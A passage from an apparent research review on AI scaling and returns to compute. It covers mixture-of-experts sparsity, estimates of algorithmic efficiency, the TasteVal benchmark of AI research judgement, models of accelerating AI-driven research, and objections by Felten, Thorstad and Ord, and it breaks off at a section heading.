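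Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, did find a decline. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts kept improving results on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, results improved and then got worse, while the models' predictions of ordinary text continued to improve. The best results came at about 6 billion total parameters, or around 20 training tokens per parameter. Results on code showed a similar pattern. Neither reinforcement learning nor a majority vote over 128 answers removed the decline.

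This is the best evidence that stored knowledge can compete with reasoning at a fixed number of operations per token. But the amount of text was fixed too, so each additional expert had less to learn from. Nakamura and colleagues say that with more data the best design might have more experts, even for reasoning. The two abilities are also hard to separate. Nakamura and colleagues count HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage, as memorisation, while Jelassi and colleagues count it as common-sense reasoning.

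In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the role of data directly by keeping the total number of training tokens fixed while repeating smaller and smaller sets of unique text. Eight repetitions did little harm to dense models with 80 million parameters. Mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters began to degrade at four repetitions and were worse than the dense models at 32. The damage depended on total parameters, as expected if spare storage makes a model more likely to memorise. This matters in practice because developers are running short of new human-written text.

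Even so, a change in training removed much of the problem. Dropout switches off random parts of a model during training, which makes it harder to memorise exact passages. With strong measures of this kind, the mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones even after more than 64 repetitions, although no measure fully made up for the lack of new text. Part of the loss under standard training was therefore avoidable, which testing that method alone would not have shown.

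### Better storage can improve reasoning

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, found that a different kind of storage can help reasoning. Ordinary transformers have no way to look things up, so they use several layers to recognise a group of tokens such as a familiar name. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese company DeepSeek, added a large lookup table called Engram. The model uses the last few tokens as an address to fetch an entry from the table, and a gate reduces the entry's effect if it doesn't fit the context.

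The experiment compared two models, each with 27 billion parameters and the same number of operations per token. One stored its extra parameters only in experts, and the other stored some of its extra parameters in the table.

| Test | Mainly measures | Gain from the table (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 3.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Science reasoning | 3.7 |
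| HumanEval | Programming | 3.0 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 2.4 |

Reasoning improved at least as much as knowledge. Cheng and colleagues think the table frees the early layers from reconstructing familiar phrases, which leaves more layers for harder work. The benefit is limited because the table cannot replace computation. In smaller models, moving 20–25% of the inactive parameters into the table worked best, and moving much more made predictions worse. Storage and reasoning still competed for parameters at that point, but the original model had not reached it.

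### Why abilities rise together across models

Scores on different benchmarks mostly rise together, and a newer, larger model usually beats an older one on both factual questions and mathematics. This is weak evidence against a trade-off between the two abilities, because the newer model usually had far more compute.

Suppose developers divide their training compute between knowledge and reasoning, and the score for each is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the compute used for it.

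| Model | Total compute | Share for knowledge | Knowledge score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80% | 19 | 13 |
| B | 100 | 20% | 13 | 19 |
| C | 10,000 | 80% | 39 | 33 |
| D | 10,000 | 20% | 33 | 39 |

Within either budget, the model with more knowledge reasons worse. Across all four models, however, the two scores have a correlation of about +0.83, because the budgets differ much more than the shares do. Differences in data and training methods can also produce a positive correlation, since better ones tend to improve many abilities at once. Kaplan and colleagues found that models improve together on familiar and unfamiliar text, but their models differed in size, so this result could also hide a trade-off.

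People's scores on different mental tests are similarly correlated, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* points out that this correlation does not make humans good at everything, and that we would be hopeless at predicting most complicated programs.

### Comparisons within one budget

To test whether two abilities compete, a researcher has to hold compute fixed and change only how a model uses it. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) did this for factual knowledge and programming in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*. For the same training compute, the best model for factual knowledge had more parameters, while the best model for programming was smaller and trained on more text. This difference remained when the training data contained equal shares of material relevant to each skill, perhaps because facts are harder to compress than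 code.

No single model size is therefore best for both skills, but the conflict may be mild. Changing the test material moved the best parameter count by more than 30% at the smallest budget and by more than 10% at the three largest. The loss curve is flat near its lowest point, so a model 10% away from the best size for one skill has only slightly higher loss on that skill.

Roberts and colleagues also changed the training text at their smallest compute budget. Raising the share of code from about 11% to 82% improved predictions of code more than moving up to the next budget with the usual mixture did. A specialist model can therefore outperform a generalist trained with more compute. The added code displaced other text, and the results suggest that a skill gets worse as its share of the data falls. This is a trade-off, but the models were trained with only 6 × 10¹⁸ operations and were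 tiny by current standards. A large model may have enough capacity and training to lose much less.

Unrelated text can also interfere with storing useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful facts with seven times as much junk, while still showing the model each useful fact 100 times. The model stored 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the loss fell to a factor of 1.3. With 100 exposures, marking the useful passages with a special token reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A hard limit on storage would not disappear so easily, so most of the interference came from how the model learned.

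Jha and colleagues found that mixing fresh web text with repeated academic papers reduced the harm from repetition. Adding web text had no comparable benefit for repeated code, possibly because code has less in common with web pages.

Training on several languages would be another good test, but it needs two controls. Suppose one model trains on English alone and another on English and twenty other languages. The first control gives both models the same total number of tokens, so the multilingual model gets less English and may score worse in English just for that reason. The second gives both the same amount of English, so the multilingual model uses more compute. Running both versions lets a researcher distinguish competition for training time from competition for storage. Storage is the more likely explanation if the multilingual model scores worse in English even with the same amount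 of English, and if the gap is smaller for larger models.

A model fine-tuned on legal text may get better at law but worse at chemistry. Researchers can test whether the loss was unavoidable by repeating the training with some of the old material mixed in, at the same total compute. If the chemistry score recovers and the legal score holds up, the loss was avoidable forgetting. If the chemistry score recovers only when the legal score falls, the two skills compete under that compute budget.

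### Building a generalist from specialists

Even if specialists perform best in their own fields, a designer could combine many of them and use a router to send each question to the right one. If the router always chose correctly, the system would match its best specialist on every question within a single field. Each answer would take about as many operations as one specialist uses, plus a small number for the router.

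Choosing the right specialist takes little data. Goldblum and colleagues consider picking the best of 100 million models by testing them all on the same 20,000 examples. With more than 99% probability, the winner's accuracy on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its test score. By their formula, picking from 10¹⁶ models with the same precision would take only 1.8 times as many examples. But the formula leaves out the compute needed to train and run all the candidates.

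They also combined two image-recognition networks, one suited to small datasets and the other to large ones, with a penalty that favoured the simpler network. The combination worked well on both kinds of dataset. But it had to run both networks for every image, so it would take up more of a fixed number of operations than either network alone.

The more obvious drawback of separate specialist models is the memory they use. Suppose ten specialists have 10 billion parameters each, and 4 billion in each store things they all need, such as grammar and arithmetic. Together they have 100 billion parameters, while a single model that stored the common part once would need 64 billion. Mixture-of-experts models avoid some of this duplication because all their experts share the same attention layers and train together.

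Questions that cross fields are harder. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* gives an invented example with three abilities (social, spatial and scientific) and measures a system's power by multiplying its scores. A specialist with scores of 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500. If it combined perfectly with another that scored 5, 100 and 5, the pair would score 100, 100 and 5, for a power of 50,000. If they communicated so badly that they scored only 21, 21 and 5, their power would be 2,205, less than that of one specialist alone. The example illustrates how poor communication between specialists can waste most of their combined ability.

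How often this trade-off arises depends on whether skills share a common core. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an exploratory essay, considers two possibilities. General intelligence could be one efficient method that works across most real problems, so improving it helps everywhere, or it could be a collection of narrow methods that each need separate improvement. The essay cites evidence from the human brain, where damage to one region can destroy the ability to recognise faces but spare the recognition of objects. In people born blind, however, the visual areas take on other tasks, such as reading braille, which suggests a more general way of learning.

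The experiments on language models fit a mixture of the two. Learning one person's birthday does not help with another's, so each new fact of this kind needs more storage. A preference for simple rules works on flight delays as well as photographs, and a model has to store it only once.

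## Checking how fast the frontier moves at fixed compute

These trade-offs depend on the methods developers had at the time of measurement. Moving along a frontier means gaining on one measure by giving up some of another, but a better method moves the frontier itself, so the same compute gives better results on every measure. If methods improve fast enough, progress can continue on fixed hardware even though each frontier gets steeper towards its end.

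### An old model and a newer one

In Epoch AI's tests of accuracy and running time, GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025, was both more accurate and faster than the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on two benchmarks, so it can't simply have traded speed for accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 got 31% of the questions right and took 8.55 seconds per question, while GPT-4.1 nano got 49% right in 5.58 seconds. On MATH Level 5, GPT-4 got 23% right in 12.4 seconds and GPT-4.1 nano got 70% right in 9.2 seconds.

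The slope of Epoch AI's fitted line gives a rough estimate of how far the frontier moved. Along that line, halving the error rate on GPQA Diamond takes about six times as long. Going from GPT-4's 69% error rate to GPT-4.1 nano's 51% is 0.44 of a halving, so it should take about 2.2 times as long as GPT-4 took, or 18.6 seconds. GPT-4.1 nano was 3.3 times as fast as this prediction, which over 22 months is nearly a doubling in speed each year. The estimate is shaky because the line comes mostly from later models, and because GPT-4's score of 31% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

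Better methods may explain only part of the improvement, and faster hardware may explain some of the rest. Epoch AI ran all the tests in 2025, but OpenAI may have kept GPT-4 on older chips. In Epoch AI's separate calculation of serving speeds, the newer H100 raised the top speed by only about 15% over the A100. A busy server or a different batch size could have affected the time more. The difference in time is therefore weak evidence of better methods on its own. Faster servers would not explain the 18 extra percentage points, though, because they don't change the model's answers.

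Extra training compute could explain some of those points. OpenAI has not published how much either model used. A developer can improve a small model by training it on far more text, or by training it to imitate a larger model, which is called distillation. Epoch AI notes that 12 of the 19 models on its frontiers have "flash", "mini" or "nano" in their names, and that such models generally rely on techniques like distillation. If the budget covers all operations, it should include a share of the compute used to train the larger model. Part of the apparent shift would then be a move along the frontier between training and inference compute.

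Price matters much less in this comparison, which is in seconds, than it would in a comparison by cost. A company could still speed up a model by serving it in smaller batches and accepting a lower profit. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, and they attribute some of the fall to competition and better serving.

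### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Researchers isolate the effect of better methods by estimating how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. If the old method needs 10²² operations to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²¹, the new one is four times as efficient. The estimates below come from Tadepalli's review of earlier work, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

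| Comparison | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 | Tadepalli |
| Image classifiers | 2.5 times | 1.4–8 | Tadepalli |
| Older and newer designs, retrained | 2.1 times | – | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Prices of open models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2 times | 1.5–6.8 | Tadepalli |
| Models on a combined capability scale | 6 times | 1–50 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* |
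| Only the models with the best algorithms | 9 times | 3–40 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* |

The 2.7-fold estimate comes from comparing the published results of 231 language models. It lies in the lower half of the two- to sixfold range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes from a 2024 study. The main difficulty is that newer models also tend to be larger, so the effect of better methods is hard to separate from that of more compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this may reduce the estimated total gain over the period by a factor of about ten.

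*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts models tested on different benchmarks on one capability scale. On this scale, capability rises by about 0.39 units when training compute increases tenfold, and by about 0.30 units a year from better methods when compute stays the same. Getting those 0.30 units from compute alone would take about six times as much compute, so better methods raised compute efficiency about sixfold a year. This result is very sensitive to the estimated effect of compute. The yearly efficiency gain would be only 2.4-fold if a tenfold increase in compute added twice as many units, and 34-fold if it added half as many.

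The estimate from prices concerns the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. It refines the roughly threefold figure from *The Price of Progress* by using GPQA Diamond alone. The data cover only a few open models over a short period.

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. A capability scale built from benchmarks can include gains from teaching models to reason before they answer, which a comparison of loss during ordinary training leaves out. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. But reasoning models also use many more operations per answer, so counting the whole gain as efficiency ignores the extra compute needed to run them.

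### Gains that depend on scale

Even a perfect measurement would not give a single rate. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with and without particular innovations to find the sources of an earlier estimate's 22,000-fold gain in language model efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Most of the changes they tested, such as newer ways of representing word order, individually made training less than twice as efficient. Because the gains overlapped, a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design, compared with the 21.7 times obtained by multiplying the separate results.

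The missing gains seem to come from methods that help more as models grow. One such method is the transformer. Before it, the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time, was common. To reach a fairly high loss, which small models can do, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute. To reach a lower loss, it needed about a twenty-ninth.

Suppose, for example, that the old method needs 1,000 times as much compute to halve its avoidable loss, while the new one needs 500 times as much, and both start from the same point.

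| Avoidable loss remaining | Old method's compute | New method's compute | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 500 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 1,000,000,000 | 125,000,000 | 8 |

If developers move down one row each year, the new method will seem to double in efficiency every year, even though nobody has improved it. With a fixed budget, developers would get the gain for their row only once.

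Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the compute budgets typical of notable models in 2023 and could account for a gain of 3,360 times. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training text contributed 3.7. Everything that worked equally well at any scale contributed only 2.6, or about 9% a year. (Tadepalli quotes larger totals from an earlier version of the paper, but the factor of 2.6 is the same.)

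The largest transformer trained in the study had 29 million parameters, which would take about 10¹⁷ operations to train at 20 tokens per parameter, but the trend was extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations. Over that distance, a small error in the LSTM's trend could change the total a lot. The study also did not include its own tests of improvements in training data, and it stops in 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, with 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have become only about 20 times as efficient over the whole period, so a developer with a small fixed compute budget would have seen much less progress than the headline figure suggests. A developer with a large fixed budget can benefit fully from a new method that works best at that scale, but may struggle to find it because such a method can look unimpressive in small tests.

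The yearly rate of improvement also depends on which older method is the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to dense transformers, the same series has a constant twofold gain, so its yearly rate of improvement is zero.

### How much AI gets from its experiments

AI companies also spend compute on experiments, and a researcher who chooses them well can learn more from the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill with eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 always wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared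 the models with the best human attempt on each task.

The compute-efficiency score is a multiplier that compares a model with an expert. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is two. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Multipliers for leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since.

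Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, which doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period and showed no such acceleration. Progress within each attempt probably explains part of the difference. When further experiments add little, matching a slightly better result takes much more compute. Suppose an expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and 1 after 40. A model that scores 5% higher throughout passes the expert's final score after little more than 20 hours, so its compute multiplier is almost two.

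The tasks are easier to learn from than much real research because each has a clear score and quick feedback. On versions of four tasks without the scoring function, the multipliers of two Claude models fell by roughly half, although four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop. The benchmark also doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related kind of judgement by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

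None of the model or human expert submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented component, meaning one with no precedent in the literature. This suggests that models have advanced on these tasks mainly by tuning and combining known methods, and progress may slow if those methods run out.

TasteVal also holds only part of the compute budget fixed. The newer models may have used far more training compute, and no model had a token limit while planning. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38% and the total cost by 53%, although the gain could have been due to chance. The benchmark therefore shows that AI can save experimental compute, but not whether it saves compute overall.

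### When AI research can speed itself up

If AI systems do more of the research that improves AI, a fixed stock of chips might produce progress at an increasing rate. Tadepalli's model describes when this would happen with a fixed number of human researchers as well. Its main equation is

rate of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology, R is the amount of research and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 because ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

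Better technology increases R in two ways. It raises efficiency, the amount of research each chip does on tasks AI can perform, and capability, the share of research tasks AI can perform. Tadepalli calculates a return for each. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The capability return is the number of times the maximum possible research doubles when cumulative research doubles. That maximum is the amount possible with unlimited AI labour, when only the remaining human tasks limit research.

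A return above one means acceleration because efficiency then grows faster than the amount of research needed for each doubling. Suppose AI does all the research and its output per chip depends only on efficiency. The first doubling of cumulative research takes a year. The second requires twice as much research, so it also takes a year if efficiency has doubled. If efficiency has more than doubled, the second takes less than a year and the third less still. Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, where r is the return.

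| Return | First doubling (years) | Second | Third | Fourth | Total for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 | 1.46 | 2.14 | 3.14 | No limit |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No limit |
| 1.07 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 21 years |
| 2.52 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 1.5 years |

The values 0.45, 1.07 and 2.52 are the bottom, middle and top of Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency. At 1.07, progress accelerates, but so slowly that the fourth doubling still takes more than ten months. The table assumes a constant return, which is unlikely over so many doublings.

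Both returns have to exceed one. If only efficiency improves quickly, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that need people limit total output. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another, a system that can do half of all research tasks could raise output at most 5.9-fold, even with unlimited AI labour. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. If only capability improves quickly, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to be shared among more tasks.

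Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by dividing the yearly growth of efficiency by the yearly growth of research staff. On a logarithmic scale, these are 0.92 and 0.86, giving a return of 1.07. The efficiency figure, equivalent to a 2.5-fold gain each year, is a weighted average of four estimates. Half of the weight goes to the adjusted prices of open models, because Tadepalli's model depends on the compute needed to run AI researchers.

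Using one estimate at a time shows how much depends on this choice:

| Efficiency estimate | Yearly gain | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| Only gains that work at any scale | 1.09 times | 0.10 |
| All gains in the retraining study | 2.1 times | 0.86 |
| Tadepalli's weighted average | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Adjusted prices of open models | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Combined capability scale | 6 times | 2.1 |

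The first row is probably too pessimistic for a company with large fixed resources, which can still benefit from methods that work best at scale. The last row is probably too optimistic for Tadepalli's purpose because it concerns training and may count gains that make models need more compute to run. If research input includes experimental compute as well as staff, it has grown faster, and the central return falls to 0.80.

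For capability, Tadepalli starts from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that this length had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software and the rest to more training compute. He then estimates how much research work consists of long tasks and concludes that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting return is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

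The estimate of how much work consists of long tasks is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including tasks of one to four hours would reduce the central return to about 1.4, which is still above one. A larger problem is that research may include short tasks that are hard to automate, such as recognising a promising result, and a measure based on task length would miss them.

In Tadepalli's simulations, both returns exceed one in 49% of cases. Only the efficiency return falls short in 37%, only the capability return in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an actual explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

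The model also leaves out experimental compute, which could slow research even if AI supplied unlimited labour. TasteVal is most relevant here, because a researcher with a multiplier of 2.3 gets the same result on the same chip in less than half the time. Better experiments can therefore partly make up for a fixed number of chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its probability that improving research judgement alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes the trend on small, tidy tasks also holds for research at the leading companies.

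### Felten on logarithmic returns

Ed Felten, a computer scientist, argued on Princeton's CITP Blog in 2018 that smarter machines might be only slightly better at designing their successors. His example was chess. Computing power and algorithms had improved exponentially for more than 30 years, while the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in a straight line. If designing machines is similar, the speed of improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence:

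rate of improvement = k × log(intelligence)

A machine with an intelligence of 1,000 would then improve three times as fast as one with an intelligence of 10, and a machine with an intelligence of 1,000,000 only six times as fast. Intelligence would grow roughly as T × log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than linear growth.

The mathematics is right, but chess is weak evidence for the premise because, as Ord notes, the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of winning. We therefore can't use it to judge whether an extra unit of intelligence helps a machine designer a little or a lot. To judge that, we need to measure an output that affects the next round of design, such as how much research a chip can do.

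TasteVal is relevant to this premise because it measures one part of designing better AI. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while final scores on TasteVal have grown about 1.8-fold a year. On that scale, returns to compute diminish, but ability at this kind of research has grown exponentially rather than linearly. Felten could reply that the scale is as arbitrary as Elo. The compute multiplier has also grown exponentially, and it avoids much of this objection because its unit is hours saved on a chip. Neither trend shows what would happen if training compute stopped growing.

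### Thorstad on ideas and bottlenecks

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law held between 1971 and 2014 only because companies put far more money and people into chip research, whose productivity fell 18-fold. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same decline, because the problems left after the easy ones are solved are harder for any researcher.

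Tadepalli accepts this premise and builds it into his model through β. Ideas can get harder to find while progress accelerates, if the supply of research grows even faster. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't settle the question on its own. The answer also depends on how much productivity falls, which is why an efficiency return of 1.07 is so inconclusive.

Recent evidence gives Thorstad some support. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and most others helped little. If future progress also depends on rare discoveries, a smooth yearly rate is a poor guide to what AI researchers will find. The lack of invented components in TasteVal also supports Thorstad, although a discovery as important as the transformer is unlikely in a benchmark with a limit of 40 chip-hours.

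Thorstad also warns that bottlenecks, the parts of a process that AI cannot speed up, limit the speed of the whole, as in Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's capability return is a test of whether AI is taking over the remaining human tasks fast enough to avoid this, and the central estimate suggests that it is. But the estimate does not cover bottlenecks in experiments or hardware.

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people through a long period of accelerating growth. He allows that research may bring rapid gains at first, but doubts that returns will stay high through many more rounds. The 2026 results do little to resolve that doubt, because a few years of data can only show that returns are high now.

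### Ord on the time each round takes

Ord's objection applies even if returns stay high. Each time AI improves its successor, someone or something must design and test the change and perhaps train a new model. Ord calls the time for one such round the generation time. Equations like Tadepalli's treat improvement as continuous, so they allow infinitely many rounds in a finite time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so growth can't become infinite by that date, however large the improvements are.

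Suppose each doubling in the earlier table is one round, the return is 2.52 and no round can take less than 30 days. The fourth doubling would otherwise take about 15 days, so from then on the system would double every 30 days. This is ordinary exponential growth, by a factor of about 4,600 a year. Growth would still accelerate despite the fixed minimum if each round brought a larger proportional gain than the last.

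The minimum time therefore does more to rule out infinite growth than dangerously fast growth. Ord makes the same point with a simpler case, in which AI makes research ten times as fast, so a decade of progress happens every year. He expects growth to speed up while generation times fall, become a fast exponential once they can fall no further, and eventually level off.

How short a round could become depends on what is being improved. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades, improving the methods of initial training takes months, and changing the software around a finished model takes seconds. With fixed hardware, the chip-making round no longer applies, but training a new model still takes time. TasteVal suggests that AI can already shorten the experimental part of a round, since a higher multiplier means fewer hours on the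 same chip. It does not measure how much the whole round can shrink.

Ord also shows that returns measured over a limited period can't prove or rule out an explosion, because growth could later speed up or slow down enough to change the outcome. He regards a return above one as some evidence for an explosion, but would also look at how the return is changing and how quickly generation times are falling. He suggests that policymakers could require leading laboratories to report generation times, especially for initial training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

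## Deciding whether a frontier implies diminishing returns

Suppose an assessor has measured a frontier and found that each further gain on one axis means giving up more of the other, as in premise 3 of the argument for diminishing returns. Two small examples show that it doesn't follow that machine intelligence brings diminishing returns.

### Two counterexamples

Let x be a system's speed, y its ability and B its compute budget. In the first example, a designer can reach any combination for which

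x² + y² ≤ B²

The frontier is a quarter of a circle with radius B. These are four designs on it when B is 10:

| Speed | Ability | Ability lost per extra unit of speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – |
| 6 | 8 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 |

Each extra unit of speed requires giving up more ability than the last, so premise 3 is true. But returns to the budget are constant. Doubling the budget to 20 doubles the radius, so maximum speed and maximum ability both rise from 10 to 20, and every design on the old frontier has a counterpart with twice the speed and twice the ability.

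In the second example, the limit is

x + y ≤ √B

Gaining one unit of speed always means losing one unit of ability, so premise 3 is false. With a budget of 100, either measure can reach 10. Doubling the budget raises that maximum only to 14.1, and reaching 20 requires a budget of 400. Returns to the budget therefore diminish even though the exchange rate between speed and ability is constant.

Returns depend on how far apart the frontiers for different budgets lie, so even a perfect measurement of the frontier for one budget cannot show whether returns diminish. For example, if B is the budget, the limits x² + y² ≤ B² and x² + y² ≤ B give the same quarter-circle when B is 1, but when B is 100 the first has a radius of 100 and the second 10. An assessor needs frontiers for at least two budgets, with the same methods available at both.

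Inferring diminishing returns from a bent frontier is correct in one common case. Suppose a designer splits a budget B into two shares, and speed x and ability y each equal the square root of their share. Then x² + y² = B, and the frontier bends because returns to each share diminish. Other frontiers bend for unrelated reasons. The frontier between speed and cost on a group of chips bends because messages take time to pass between them, which doesn't affect whether a second group of chips would double the output.

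Diminishing returns don't imply a ceiling either. The computer scientist Toby Walsh suggested that an AI system might improve itself endlessly while its total gain stayed bounded, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never passes 2. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … also has shrinking terms but eventually passes any number. (It is slow. Passing 10 takes more than 12,000 terms.)

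### How sharing work bends a frontier

Frontiers between accuracy and average time tend to show diminishing returns whatever the models are like. Suppose one model gets 50% of questions right in 1 second each and another gets 90% right in 9 seconds. A company that sends half the questions to each, at random, gets 70% right in an average of 5 seconds. Varying the share sent to each model gives a straight line between the two, along which each extra second adds 5 percentage points.

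A third model takes 5 seconds. If it gets 60% right, returns to time seem to increase, because the first 4 extra seconds add 10 points and the next 4 add 30. But splitting the questions evenly between the first two models takes the same average time and gets 70% right, so the third model isn't worth using, and the frontier is the straight line between the first two. If the third model gets 80% right, it beats the mixture and belongs on the frontier. Returns then diminish, from 7.5 points per second up to that model to 2.5 after it.

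Mixing removes every stretch of a frontier where returns would increase, leaving only stretches where they are constant or falling. A weak version of premise 3, that the exchange rate never improves, is therefore true of every frontier that includes mixtures. Because this follows from arithmetic, confirming it is not evidence about intelligence.

The argument works only for averages over many questions. A user who needs every answer within 5 seconds can't use the slow model, and a mixture doesn't help with a single proof that only the slow model can find. The company also needs enough memory for both models.

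If the company can reliably check answers, it can do much better than a random mixture by sending every question to the fast model first and passing only the half it gets wrong to the slow model. If the slow model can solve everything the fast one can, and takes 9 seconds on any question, easy or hard, the pair gets 90% right in an average of 5.5 seconds, excluding checking time.

### Power laws and larger budgets

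The usual way to describe returns to larger budgets is a power law:

reducible error = k × compute^(−a)

The reducible error is the part that more compute can remove, and k and a are constants. Halving the reducible error multiplies the compute needed by 2^(1/a), as in the earlier fit of error rates to running time.

| Exponent | Compute needed to halve the error | Error removed by ten times the compute |
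|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,048,576 times | 11% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 21% |
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 60% |
| 1 | 2 times | 90% |

With an exponent of 0.05, halving the reducible error a second time takes another millionfold increase in compute, which brings the total to a trillion times the original. Returns diminish severely but never suddenly stop, because each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining reducible error. Returns look worse when measured by total loss, which includes any irreducible error. If a model's loss is 2.0 and 1.7 of that is irreducible, a millionfold increase in compute lowers the total only to 1.85.

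An older forecast for AI-written computer programs shows that such a curve can accurately describe the returns to compute and still underestimate progress. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. The same trend gave 80% for a billion dollars and 90% for a trillion. Going from 80% to 90% would therefore take a thousand times the money to halve the failures, an exponent of about 0.1. But the record pass rates were already above those figures when CSET wrote, because people had found better ways to use existing models.

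### Ord's scaling paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord explains what Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 for language models means. If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, the compute required grows with the 20th power of accuracy, the data with the 11th and the number of parameters with the 13th. Computer scientists rarely call a method practical if the resources it needs grow faster than the third power. Yet leading researchers took these curves as a reason to build ever larger models, and the models became far more useful.

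Ord's explanation is that there was a lot of room to increase spending. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. On his account, better algorithms don't cure the poor returns to each operation, because they divide the compute needed by some factor and leave the exponent alone. (Some methods do gain more at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found, so this is not always true.)

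The loss may also be a poor guide to what people get from a model. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, 70 times the compute lowers the loss by only 19%, but few users would describe GPT-4 as only 19% better than GPT-3. Halving the loss from 6 to 3, the case Ord uses, reduces a model's uncertainty from the equivalent of choosing among about 400 equally likely tokens to choosing among about 20. Ord allows that practical benefits, especially financial ones, may grow much faster than the technical measures.

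In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord argues that gains which need exponentially growing inputs can't last, and guesses that the contribution of extra compute to AI progress will roughly halve. Progress could still continue for a long time if new ways to use compute arrive as the gains from old ones flatten. Ord expected little slowdown in 2026 but an appreciable one from 2027.

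### The scaling wall and a score that stops at 100%

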